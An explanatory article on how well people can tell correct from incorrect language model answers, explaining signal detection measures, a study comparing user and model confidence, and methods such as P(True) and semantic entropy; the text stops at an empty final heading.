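# Users' ability to tell correct from incorrect language model answers

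## What it means to tell a right answer from a wrong one

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program that generates text in reply to a question or an instruction. Language models answer questions on almost any subject, and some of their answers are wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists study how well users can pick out the wrong ones. In a typical experiment, participants read a question and a model's answer, then either accept or reject the answer or estimate how likely it is to be correct. The researchers compare these judgments with the truth. Some experiments also judge the answers by the model's internal confidence, a number that researchers compute from the probabilities the model uses to generate text.

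*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) includes a physics question that shows why it can be hard to tell a right answer from a wrong one. A moving 1.5 kg cart hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. Immediately afterwards, do the two carts have the same velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum? Suppose a model tells a user who never studied physics that the answer is linear momentum, because momentum stays constant in a collision. The reply is fluent and its reason is a real law of physics, but the answer is wrong. The joined carts have the same velocity, and since momentum is mass times velocity, the heavier cart has three times the momentum of the lighter one. A reply that named velocity, with a line about objects moving off together, would have looked about as good to this user, who has to accept or reject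 the one reply they see.

A language model's answer can be fluent but wrong because of how the model produces text. In training, it learns which pieces of text tend to follow others. When it answers, it computes a probability for every possible next piece (a "token", meaning a word or part of a word), adds one to the text, and repeats. A sentence about the conservation of momentum fits the pattern of a physics explanation whether or not it settles the question about the carts. This procedure doesn't check the finished sentence against the facts unless a developer adds a step that does, such as a web search. Developers also adjust their models toward replies that people prefer. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, suggest that this may be why models rarely express doubt, since people tend to prefer replies without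 it.

The model's doubt can still show in its probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can see how much probability the model gave to each letter. Model confidence is a number like this, computed from the model, for how likely its answer is to be correct. User confidence is the probability a person gives that the answer is correct. Ordinary users see only the text, so they have to base their confidence on the wording and what they already know. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate how the two can differ with a made-up case in which model confidence is 0.46 and user confidence is 0.95.

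### Trust, reliance, calibration and discrimination

In everyday speech, the physics user is deciding whether to "trust" the model. Researchers distinguish between the several things that word covers, because they can vary separately.

Trust, in the narrower sense, is an attitude toward the system as a whole. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, contrast this attitude with reliance, the observable behaviour of acting on the system's advice. The two often go together. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argued that trust guides reliance above all where a system is too complex for its users to understand completely, as a language model surely is. But a student with two minutes left in a test may copy an answer from a model she thinks poorly of, and another student who thinks highly of the model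 may reject an answer because it contradicts the textbook.

Unlike trust and reliance, calibration and discrimination are defined by whether answers are correct. Calibration is how closely a user's stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated user says "75 percent" about many answers, about three quarters of them should be correct. Discrimination is how well a user's ratings or verdicts separate correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the user's general level of trust.

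A user can trust a model the right amount and still be bad at spotting its errors. For example, two hypothetical users, Ruth and Daniel, read the same 100 answers, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. (In a real experiment, the researchers choose that proportion.) Both know that the model is right about 80 percent of the time, and each accepts 80 answers.

Ruth can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, so she chooses which 80 to accept more or less at random. She accepts 64 of the 80 correct answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Daniel accepts 76 of the correct answers and only 4 of the wrong ones. Because both accept 80 answers, they would look the same on a questionnaire about trust or in a count of how often each relied on the model. If Ruth had to estimate the chance that each answer was correct, she would write "80 percent" a hundred times and be perfectly calibrated, but her ratings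 would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

Ruth gave 68 right verdicts, accepting 64 correct answers and rejecting 4 wrong ones. She would have given 80 if she had simply accepted all 100 answers. Daniel gave 92. The share of right verdicts is therefore a poor measure of discrimination when most answers are correct, because someone who accepts everything still scores well.

A person's confidence can also be too high overall and still separate right answers from wrong ones. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) describe an imaginary person who gets 60 percent of a general knowledge test right. She gives each of her correct answers a 90 percent chance of being correct, and each of her errors 80 percent. She is badly overconfident, but anyone who noticed the pattern could use her ratings to sort every right answer from every wrong one. The example is about confidence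 in one's own answers, but the same reasoning applies to confidence in another person's answers or a model's.

Researchers who study AI advice often call their goal "appropriate reliance". The definition that Raees and Papangelis adopt requires users to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and then act on that judgment. A user who senses that something is wrong with the momentum answer but hands it in anyway has met only the first requirement. Raees and Papangelis also don't apply the term to users who simply go along with a highly accurate system, even when the results are good, because those users would accept an error just as readily.

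### Acceptance rates, sensitivity and criterion

When users either accept an answer as correct or reject it, two rates describe their performance. The correct acceptance rate is the share of correct answers they accept, and the false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect answers they accept. Ruth's rates are 0.80 and 0.80, and Daniel's are 0.95 and 0.20. Both rates are necessary because anyone can reach a correct acceptance rate of 1 by accepting every answer.

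Researchers turn the pair into a measure of ability using signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, in tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the reasoning and the formulas. When a reader judges model answers, each answer seems plausible to some degree. Correct answers seem more plausible on average, but plausibility varies, so some wrong answers seem more plausible than some right ones. A plot of how often each level of plausibility occurs has one bell curve for the correct answers and another, further to the left, for the incorrect ones. The reader accepts any answer whose plausibility is above some threshold.

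Readers can therefore differ in the distance between their curves, called sensitivity or d′ ("d-prime"), and in the position of their threshold, called the criterion or c.

d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(correct acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. The curve is centred at 0 and has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. Half of the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 percent lies to the left of 1, so z(0.84) is roughly 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is roughly −1. Proportions near 0 or 1 have z values far from the centre.

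A d′ of 0 means that the judge can't tell correct from incorrect answers, and larger values mean better discrimination. A negative c means that the judge leans toward saying "correct", a positive c means that the judge leans toward saying "incorrect", and a c of 0 means that the judge leans neither way. For Daniel, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.20) is −0.84, which gives a d′ of 2.49 and a c of −0.40. Ruth's two z values are identical, so her d′ is 0.

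| Judge | Correct acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Daniel | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| Lenient reader | 0.93 | 0.31 | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| Strict reader | 0.69 | 0.07 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The lenient reader's rates come from a worked example in Stanislaw and Todorov. The strict reader is the same person with a threshold one standard deviation higher. Suppose a warning about AI errors caused the change. The false acceptance rate falls from 31 percent to 7 percent, but the share of correct answers the reader rejects rises from 7 percent to 31 percent, and d′ stays the same. Reporting only the false acceptance rate would make the warning look like a great success, when it has made the reader more suspicious of every answer and no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The warning may still be worthwhile if accepting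 a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

Separating d′ from c requires assuming that both curves are bell-shaped and have the same spread. If either assumption is false, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. Researchers can't test these assumptions with accept-or-reject verdicts; they need graded ratings. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread the more doubtful assumption.

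Short experiments often produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, which have infinite z values. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of accepted answers and 1 to each total. If Daniel had accepted all 80 correct answers, the correction would make his acceptance rate for them 80.5 out of 81 and his false acceptance rate 4.5 out of 21, so his d′ would be about 3.3 instead of infinite.

Studies differ in which answers they use to compute the two rates. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to people who receive advice from AI systems, but counts only the cases in which the person's first judgment differed from the advice. Its d′ therefore measures how well people know when to change their minds. The physics user had no first judgment, so the rates for someone in that position have to cover every answer, and the resulting d′ isn't comparable with the one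 in *Beyond AI advice*.

### Confidence ratings, AUC and calibration error

A verdict of "accept" doesn't show whether the user was certain or barely persuaded, so many experiments ask users to rate their confidence that an answer is correct from 0 to 100 percent. The usual measure of discrimination is then the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every correct answer was rated above every incorrect one.

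Suppose a user gives three correct answers ratings of 80, 60 and 40 percent, and three incorrect answers ratings of 70, 30 and 20 percent. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one makes nine pairs. The correct answer rated 80 ranks above all three incorrect ones, while those rated 60 and 40 each rank above only the two rated 30 and 20. The correct answer therefore ranks higher in 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.78.

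The AUC formula in Steyvers and colleagues' paper counts a pair only if the correct answer has the strictly higher score, so ties earn nothing. Taken literally, it would give Ruth, who rated all hundred answers at 80 percent, an AUC of 0. The usual convention awards half a point for a tie, which gives her the appropriate AUC of 0.5.

The "curve" in the name comes from treating each rating as a possible threshold for accepting answers. Accepting only answers rated 80 or more gives one pair of rates, for correct and false acceptance, and accepting those rated 70 or more gives another. Plotting correct acceptance against false acceptance for every threshold produces the curve, and the area beneath it equals the share of winning pairs. Stanislaw and Todorov interpret this area more intuitively, as how often the judge would pick the correct item if it appeared beside an incorrect one.

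The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the ratings into bins of equal width, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Six answers are far too few for a serious estimate, but they are enough to show the method. The answers are split into two bins, one for confidence ratings up to 50 and one for ratings above 50. Average confidence is 30 percent in the lower bin, where one in three answers is correct, and 70 percent in the upper bin, where two in three are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 3.3 percentage points in both bins, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is also 3.3 points, which is very good.

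If every rating rises by 20 points, the correct answers are rated 100, 80 and 60, and the incorrect ones 90, 50 and 40. The order does not change, so the correct answer is still rated higher in the same seven pairs and the AUC is still 0.78. Calibration, however, is much worse. The lower bin now has two answers with an average confidence of 45 percent, and both are wrong. The upper bin has four with an average of 82.5 percent, and three are correct. The gaps are 45 and 7.5 points, and weighting them by two sixths and four sixths gives an ECE of 20 points.

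Subtracting 20 from this user's ratings fixes the problem, but no such adjustment fixes poor discrimination. If a user gives right and wrong answers the same spread of ratings, rescaling the ratings can't separate the two.

ECE measures the size of each gap between confidence and accuracy, but not its direction, so the same value can come from a user who believes too much, one who believes too little, or a mixture of the two. Researchers usually also plot confidence against accuracy to see which it is.

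If the two assumptions behind d′ hold, AUC and d′ can each be calculated from the other. A d′ of 2.00 corresponds to an AUC of 0.92. An AUC of 0.60 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36, which means the two bell curves lie almost on top of each other. AUC is safer for comparing a user with a model, though, because it doesn't need the bell-curve assumptions. Fleming and Lau warn that these assumptions fail badly when the ratings concern the judge's own answers, as model confidence does.

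Researchers can compute AUC and ECE from any set of confidence ratings, including users' and the model's. The difference between the two AUCs is the discrimination gap, and the difference between the two ECEs is the calibration gap. The comparison is fair only if both sets of ratings cover the same answers. Obvious errors are easier to catch than subtle ones, so a judge who rated more of the obvious ones would look better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

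## The gap between users' judgments and the model's own confidence

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues compared user confidence and model confidence for the same answers. The paper is the main evidence that a model's internal confidence is a better guide to which of its answers are correct than users' judgments are. UC Irvine (2025), the lead author's university, announced the paper with a simpler finding, that people overestimate how accurate language models are.

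### How the researchers compared users with models

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered four-option questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. The smaller version of GPT-4o, gpt-4o-mini, answered trivia questions from TriviaQA, usually in a word or two.

For the multiple-choice questions, model confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, divided by its total probability for A, B, C and D. The trivia questions had no answer letters, so Steyvers and colleagues showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model gave to "true".

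The researchers computed the model's confidence for all 14,042 MMLU test questions and for 5,000 trivia questions. From these they selected 350 MMLU questions for each of the two models, 35 in each of ten subjects, and 336 trivia questions. They spread the selection roughly evenly over the range of model confidence so that participants would see questions at every level of difficulty. Few MMLU answers had a confidence below 0.4, so the selection included fewer questions in that range. On the selected questions, GPT-3.5 was right 55 percent of the time, PaLM2 50 percent and GPT-4o 63 percent.

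The researchers then used a second prompt to tell the model which answer it had given and ask for an explanation. Participants read the question and the explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They never saw the model's confidence. On the MMLU questions, they also chose their own answer afterwards. The researchers left this step out for the trivia questions because it might have tempted participants to look up the answers.

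The 301 participants in Experiments 1 and 2 were native English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant judged 40 questions. Experiment 1 used the models' ordinary explanations and had 122 participants (41 for GPT-3.5, 39 for PaLM2 and 42 for GPT-4o). The other 179 took part in Experiment 2, which varied the wording and length of the explanations.

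### What Experiment 1 found

With all three models, users were slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the model's confidence was a clearly better indicator of correctness than users' judgments. The gaps in the table are differences between the figures that Steyvers and colleagues report.

| Model and questions | Model AUC | User AUC | Discrimination gap | Model ECE | User ECE | Calibration gap |
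|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.160 |
| PaLM2, MMLU | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.137 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.024 |

On the MMLU questions, users' calibration error came mainly from overconfidence. They often gave answers very high ratings, but those answers were right much less often than the ratings implied. Both models were also overconfident, but less so.

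On the trivia questions, the discrimination gap is the widest of the three, but the calibration gap almost disappears. By calibration error alone, users' estimates were nearly as good as GPT-4o's own confidence. But ECE ignores the direction of errors, and the model's confidence was mostly too low while users' confidence was often too high. The researchers also computed a measure that counts only overconfidence, which was 0.008 for the model and 0.084 for users.

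### How many wrong answers the gap lets through

One way to picture a difference of 0.16 in AUC is to compare how many wrong answers a user and a program would catch if each wrongly flagged 20 percent of the right answers. The user would flag the least convincing answers for checking, and the program would flag those with the lowest model confidence.

AUC alone doesn't settle this, because it averages over all possible thresholds. It does if the assumptions behind d′ hold, and Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give the formula for that case:

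AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here d is d′, the distance between the two bell curves, and Φ is the inverse of z. Solving for d gives d = √2 × z(AUC).

For an AUC of 0.75, z is 0.674 and d, the distance between the centres of the right and wrong answers, is 0.954 standard deviations. If the wrong answers are centred at 0, the right answers are centred at 0.954. A fifth of any bell curve lies more than 0.842 standard deviations below its centre, so the threshold that flags 20 percent of the right answers is 0.954 − 0.842 = 0.112. Φ(0.112), or about 54 percent, of the wrong answers fall below that threshold.

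For an AUC of 0.59, z is 0.228 and d is 0.322. The threshold is 0.322 − 0.842 = −0.520, and Φ(−0.520) is about 0.30, so flagging would catch about 30 percent of incorrect answers, compared with 20 percent if answers were flagged at random.

In a batch of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, each method therefore flags 10 right answers by mistake. Model confidence correctly flags 27 of the wrong answers, compared with 15 for the user and 10 for chance. Model confidence has a substantial advantage, but it still misses 23 of the 50 errors.

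The equal-spread assumption probably makes the program look somewhat better than it is. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the assumption on three small, freely downloadable models, using the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the model's confidence. The assumption failed in all 42 conditions because confidence varied more among right answers than among wrong ones. In the two models trained to follow instructions, the spread for wrong answers was often around 0.6 times that for right answers. With that ratio, a program with an AUC of 0.75 would catch about 46 percent of the errors instead of 54. If the users' curves had equal spreads, their figure would stay at 30 percent, so a smaller gap would remain.

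The shape of the curves matters much more when the target error rate is lower. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model with an AUC of 0.71, which it describes as typical of the confidence signals in the literature. To cut its error rate from 25 to 5 percent, that model must discard 52 percent of its correct answers. With two equal bell curves and the same AUC, the loss would be about 94 percent. Either loss would be too high for most uses. The paper calls this shortfall from perfect separation the "discriminative gap", which is different from the gap between models and users.

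### Does the text lack the signal, or do readers miss it?

The phrase "what people think they know" in the study's title suggests that readers don't get a full picture of the model's confidence. Explanations for right and wrong answers may look so similar that even a careful reader has few clues, in which case developers would have to change what models write. Or the explanations may contain clues that people overlook, and training readers might help.

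The way the researchers produced the explanations gives some reason to think that the clues are absent. The prompt was the same whether model confidence was 0.3 or 0.95. It stated the answer and asked the model to explain it, with no mention of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that once a model has committed to an answer, it generates text that makes this answer likely, and that this text sounds assertive. They compare this to people who overrate an option after choosing it. Experiment 2 also suggests that the clues are absent, since it showed that readers can use a plain signal when there is one. User AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 when explanations contained hedges matched to model confidence.

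The ordinary explanations may still have contained something useful. A wrong answer may come with a false step that a specialist would catch, but right answers sometimes come with false steps too. In Experiment 2, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, velocity, in one of its explanations for the question about the colliding carts, but its reason was that velocity is conserved in collisions, when in fact momentum is. A physicist who marked answers down for bad reasoning would have marked this one down even though it was correct.

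Researchers could separate the two possibilities by giving the same explanations to better judges, such as physicists for the physics answers. Because physicists would already know many of the answers, half of them should see only the answer and the other half the answer with its explanation. If the second group were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, the explanations must contain something that a knowledgeable reader can use. The same comparison with lay readers would show whether the explanations help them at all.

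Researchers could instead train a program to judge explanations by their wording, using many examples labelled right or wrong, and test it on new questions. An AUC of 0.70 would mean that the wording contains clues that readers miss. An AUC near 0.59 would be harder to interpret, since the program might just be weak. Researchers would also need to keep the program from relying on subject knowledge, so they couldn't simply ask a stronger language model to grade the answers. Steyvers and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could try this on their explanations.

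*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compares several ways of predicting whether a model's answer is correct. It reports an AUC of 0.80 for predictors that use neither the model's token probabilities nor its internal activations, the same as for the token probabilities themselves. This suggests that a judge may be able to do well without looking inside the model. It doesn't show that users can, because a predictor of this kind can learn from many earlier answers, while a user has only one reply.

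Part of the gap may also arise because readers are less able than the model to answer the questions themselves. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) uses signal detection theory to argue that how well confidence separates right from wrong depends heavily on ability at the task itself. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research in which lay people scored about 35 percent on questions like these, where guessing would give 25 percent. GPT-3.5 scored 55 percent on the questions selected for it. The researchers wanted participants without specialist knowledge, so that their ratings would depend on the explanations. The study therefore compares a model that can answer some physics and law questions with people who mostly can't, and reading the explanations better wouldn't close that part of the gap.

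The trivia results complicate this account a little. Ordinary adults presumably know more about trivia than about professional law, yet user AUC on trivia was 0.592, no better than on MMLU. But the model and the questions also differed, so the table's three rows can't be used to tell how much users' knowledge matters.

### How the design affects the size of the gap

Selecting questions by model confidence didn't inflate the models' AUCs overall, even though it guaranteed a wide range of confidence scores, which might be expected to raise them. Steyvers and colleagues also report AUCs for the full sets of questions. GPT-3.5's AUC was 0.78 on the full set and 0.75 on the selection. GPT-4o's fell from 0.85 to 0.78, while PaLM2's rose from 0.73 to 0.75.

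The selection's effect on users' scores is unknown because no participants rated a natural sample. The selection replaced many easy questions with hard ones, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85 percent on the full trivia sample to 63 percent on the selected questions. Some of the easy questions were probably easy for people too, and confident ratings on them would have raised user AUC. The gap on an ordinary mix of questions could be wider or narrower than the one in the table.

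The two AUCs are also computed differently. The model's AUC is calculated once, over 350 or 336 answers. For users, the researchers computed an AUC for each participant, over about 40 answers, and averaged the results. Averaging is fairer to users than pooling everyone's ratings, because one person's 60 percent may express as much belief as another's 90.

The average describes a typical participant quite well, but it doesn't show which ones were good. If a person's true AUC is 0.59, their measured AUC on 20 right and 20 wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.09, by a common approximation, so they could score 0.70 or more by luck. Most of this noise cancels out over 40 participants, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.16. But 40 answers per person are too few to tell whether a few participants really were as good as the model.

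Ties could matter more, since the formula printed in the paper gives them no credit. They would mostly lower users' scores, because people often repeat round numbers and token probabilities rarely coincide. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, users' AUC would have dropped by 0.05 for every 10% of pairs that tied, and ties in about a third of the pairs would have been enough to produce the whole gap. However, they say they used the Mann–Whitney approach, a standard method that normally gives ties half credit, so the error may be only in the printed formula. Someone could check this using the public data.

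The procedure also differs from everyday use in that the models chose a letter immediately and explained it afterwards. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text could show hesitation or a change of mind that an explanation written afterwards would not.

### Is there still a gap with current models?

No one appears to have used current models to repeat the full comparison, which tests readers and model confidence on the same answers. All three models in the study are now several generations old. Steyvers and Peters reuse the GPT-3.5 results, including the model's AUC of 0.778, but do not test any new readers.

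Li and Steyvers ran a new experiment in which 110 people watched coloured dots move across a screen and named the most frequent colour. An AI assistant gave each person a prediction with a confidence score. People made better decisions when the assistant's confidence separated its right predictions from its wrong ones more clearly. This is a good reason to care about a model's AUC, which measures that separation, but the assistant gave no explanations for participants to judge.

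*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) comes closer to measuring the users' side of the gap. Each participant saw four correct and four incorrect answers from an AI system and judged whether each was correct, losing 25 cents of their bonus for every mistake. Depending on their group, participants saw the answer alone, the model's reasoning, a summary of the reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. To measure a discrimination gap, researchers would also need the model's confidence in each answer.

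In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models up to 1,500 MMLU questions in March and April 2026 and asked them to state their confidence from 0 to 100. AUCs ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, to 0.806 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.649. These AUCs are based on stated confidence rather than token probabilities, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.751 for GPT-3.5. They do suggest that the gap between a model's confidence and its users' judgments isn't necessarily larger for newer models.

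A higher AUC can also affect users in different ways. Cacioli examined how newer models answered questions that their predecessors had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, average confidence on the errors that remained fell from 89 to 81, so the newer model's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83 percent of the questions that Gemma 3 27B had confidently got wrong, but confidence on the rest hardly changed. Its users would see fewer errors, but its stated confidence would give them little warning of those that remained.

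The experiment is harder to repeat with better models. Opus 4.6 got 95 percent of its MMLU questions right, so a participant shown 40 of them at random would see about two wrong answers, far too few to measure how well they can tell right from wrong answers. Researchers would have to use harder questions or select for wrong answers, and either choice could change how easy the errors are to spot.

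How researchers measure model confidence can also change the size of the gap or reverse it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and computed the token probabilities of the same answers after different prompts. The average AUC was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Compared with the users in Experiment 1, the models would be slightly behind by the first measure and about as far ahead as GPT-3.5 was by the second.

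On some questions, the model's confidence has little advantage over readers' judgments, however researchers measure it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Gemma 3 27B has an AUC of 0.62 from token probabilities and about 0.55 from stated confidence. Nobody has measured how well readers judge the same answers, but readers who did as well as those in Experiment 1 would score slightly below the token probabilities and above the stated confidence.

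## How a model's confidence in an answer is measured

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in an answer in several ways, which can give different scores for the same answer. They can use the probability the model assigns to the answer, ask the model whether the answer is true, or check whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. They can also train a classifier on the model's internal activity or ask the model to state its confidence. These methods require different kinds of access to the model and miss different errors.

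### The probability of the answer itself

The multiple-choice scores in the previous section were normalised, meaning that each letter's probability was divided by the total for the four letters. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.30, A 0.06, C 0.03 and D 0.01, which add up to 0.40. The remaining 0.60 goes to other first words, such as "The" or "Sure". The normalised confidence in B is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75.

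Dividing a letter's probability by the total for all the answer letters hides that the model would probably have started with something other than a letter. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that chat models often open with words like "Certainly", and that their first-token probabilities match their accuracy poorly.

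The score is also relative. The four normalised probabilities add up to 1 even if every option is wrong, so a high score may only mean that the other options looked worse. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was biased against the new option.

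For an answer in free text, every token has a probability, and multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. This penalises length. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72, while one of ten tokens at 0.9 each scores only 0.35. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms instead:

average log-probability = (1 ÷ number of tokens) × sum of log(probability of each token)

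When the averages are converted back to probabilities, the short answer now scores 0.85 and the long one 0.90. The average still mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model may assign nearly all its probability to answers that name Paris as the capital of France, but split that probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

The average also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. Cacioli raised it from 0.1 to 2.0 on TriviaQA. The AUC rose from 0.738 to 0.809 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.620 to 0.764 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, because the scores spread out. But accuracy fell, so a user would be worse off with the higher temperature despite the better AUC. The version of Llama without instruction training went from 59 percent correct to 34 percent.

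### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also developed P(True), the method behind the trivia scores in the previous section. Their prompt shows the model its own answer, labeled a "proposed answer", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The confidence score is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". Unlike the probability of the answer itself, this score doesn't depend directly on how many ways the answer can be phrased.

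Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 percent. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its AUC. The models were also worse at judging their own answers than answers from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between true and false, because it would seldom generate an answer it rates as clearly implausible.

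The scores improved when the prompt also listed five answers the model had generated for the same question. This helped substantially with short answers but less with computer programs and worked mathematics problems.

### Agreement across repeated answers

Repeated answers can also provide a score by themselves. If a model answers a question ten times and keeps changing its mind, at least some of the answers must be wrong. Counting exact matches would miss answers that agree in different words, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgment. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the different meanings:

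semantic entropy = −sum over meanings of [share of answers × ln(share of answers)]

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, in ten different wordings. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne.

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
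| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy of the ten answers is 0.90. It would be 0 if they all meant Canberra, and 2.30 if each had a different meaning. Treating each wording as a separate answer would also give 2.30, which would overstate the model's uncertainty.

A simpler score is the share of answers with the most common meaning, which is 0.6 here. If the other four answers named four different cities, that share would stay the same, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

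Semantic entropy is calculated for a question rather than for a particular answer, so a user who received "Melbourne" would get the same score of 0.90 as one who received "Canberra". A better way to judge a particular answer would be the share of repeated answers that agree with it, which is 0.1 for Melbourne and 0.6 for Canberra.

This example uses the "discrete" version, which only counts answers. The full version weights each meaning by the token probabilities of its answers, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well. They tested models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. The models tested are now old, so the methods may rank differently on current ones.

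Grouping can go wrong when answers differ in detail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes gave the full date and sometimes just the year. The method put these in separate groups, so it treated a correct answer as doubtful.

Longer texts need more steps, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they cover. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer every question three more times. The entropy of the answers, averaged over a claim's questions, predicted whether the claim was true better than asking GPT-4 directly did.

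### Errors the model makes every time

Repeated sampling can't detect an error that the model makes consistently. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer 95 percent of the time. There is a 60 percent chance that all ten sampled answers will be Sydney, which gives an entropy of 0, and a 91 percent chance that at least nine will be. A model that gave the right answer, Canberra, 95 percent of the time would produce the same pattern of scores. Taking more samples would give a more precise estimate of the 95 percent but wouldn't distinguish the two models.

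Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change with the random choices made during generation. They say it doesn't help with errors learned from bad training data or with systematic failures of reasoning. Token probabilities have the same weakness, since the model in the example gives Sydney a high probability. P(True) has it too, because the new question goes to a model that has learned the same error.

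Consistent errors limit the AUC of any such score. Suppose a score has an AUC of 0.90 for the errors that vary, but a third of all errors are consistent and are scored just like correct answers. The overall AUC is then ⅔ × 0.90 + ⅓ × 0.50, or about 0.77. Even if the score separated the errors that vary from correct answers perfectly, the overall AUC would be only about 0.83.

### Classifiers trained on the model's activations

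As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers collect the activations for many questions, mark the model's answers right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the mark from the activations. The classifier could, in principle, learn to recognise some consistent errors. This method requires access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers.

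Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor of this kind, called P(IK), for "I know". They generated 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an added output, to predict from the question alone how often it would be right. The AUC was 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. When the researchers added LAMBADA and two other kinds of task to the training, the AUC rose to 0.853 on LAMBADA and to 0.752 on mathematics, which was still not in the training.

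A model trained to predict from the question alone whether it will answer correctly may only be learning which questions are hard for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that were trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so their predictions reflect more than general difficulty.

Farquhar and colleagues tried a simpler classifier that leaves the language model unchanged and uses only its final activations. Its average AUC was 0.687, and it did worse when the new questions came from a different set than the training questions. The classifier could in principle detect consistent errors but still performed worse than semantic entropy, so they concluded that a large share of the errors were ones that vary between answers to the same question. That share may be different in newer models.

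### Confidence stated in numbers or words

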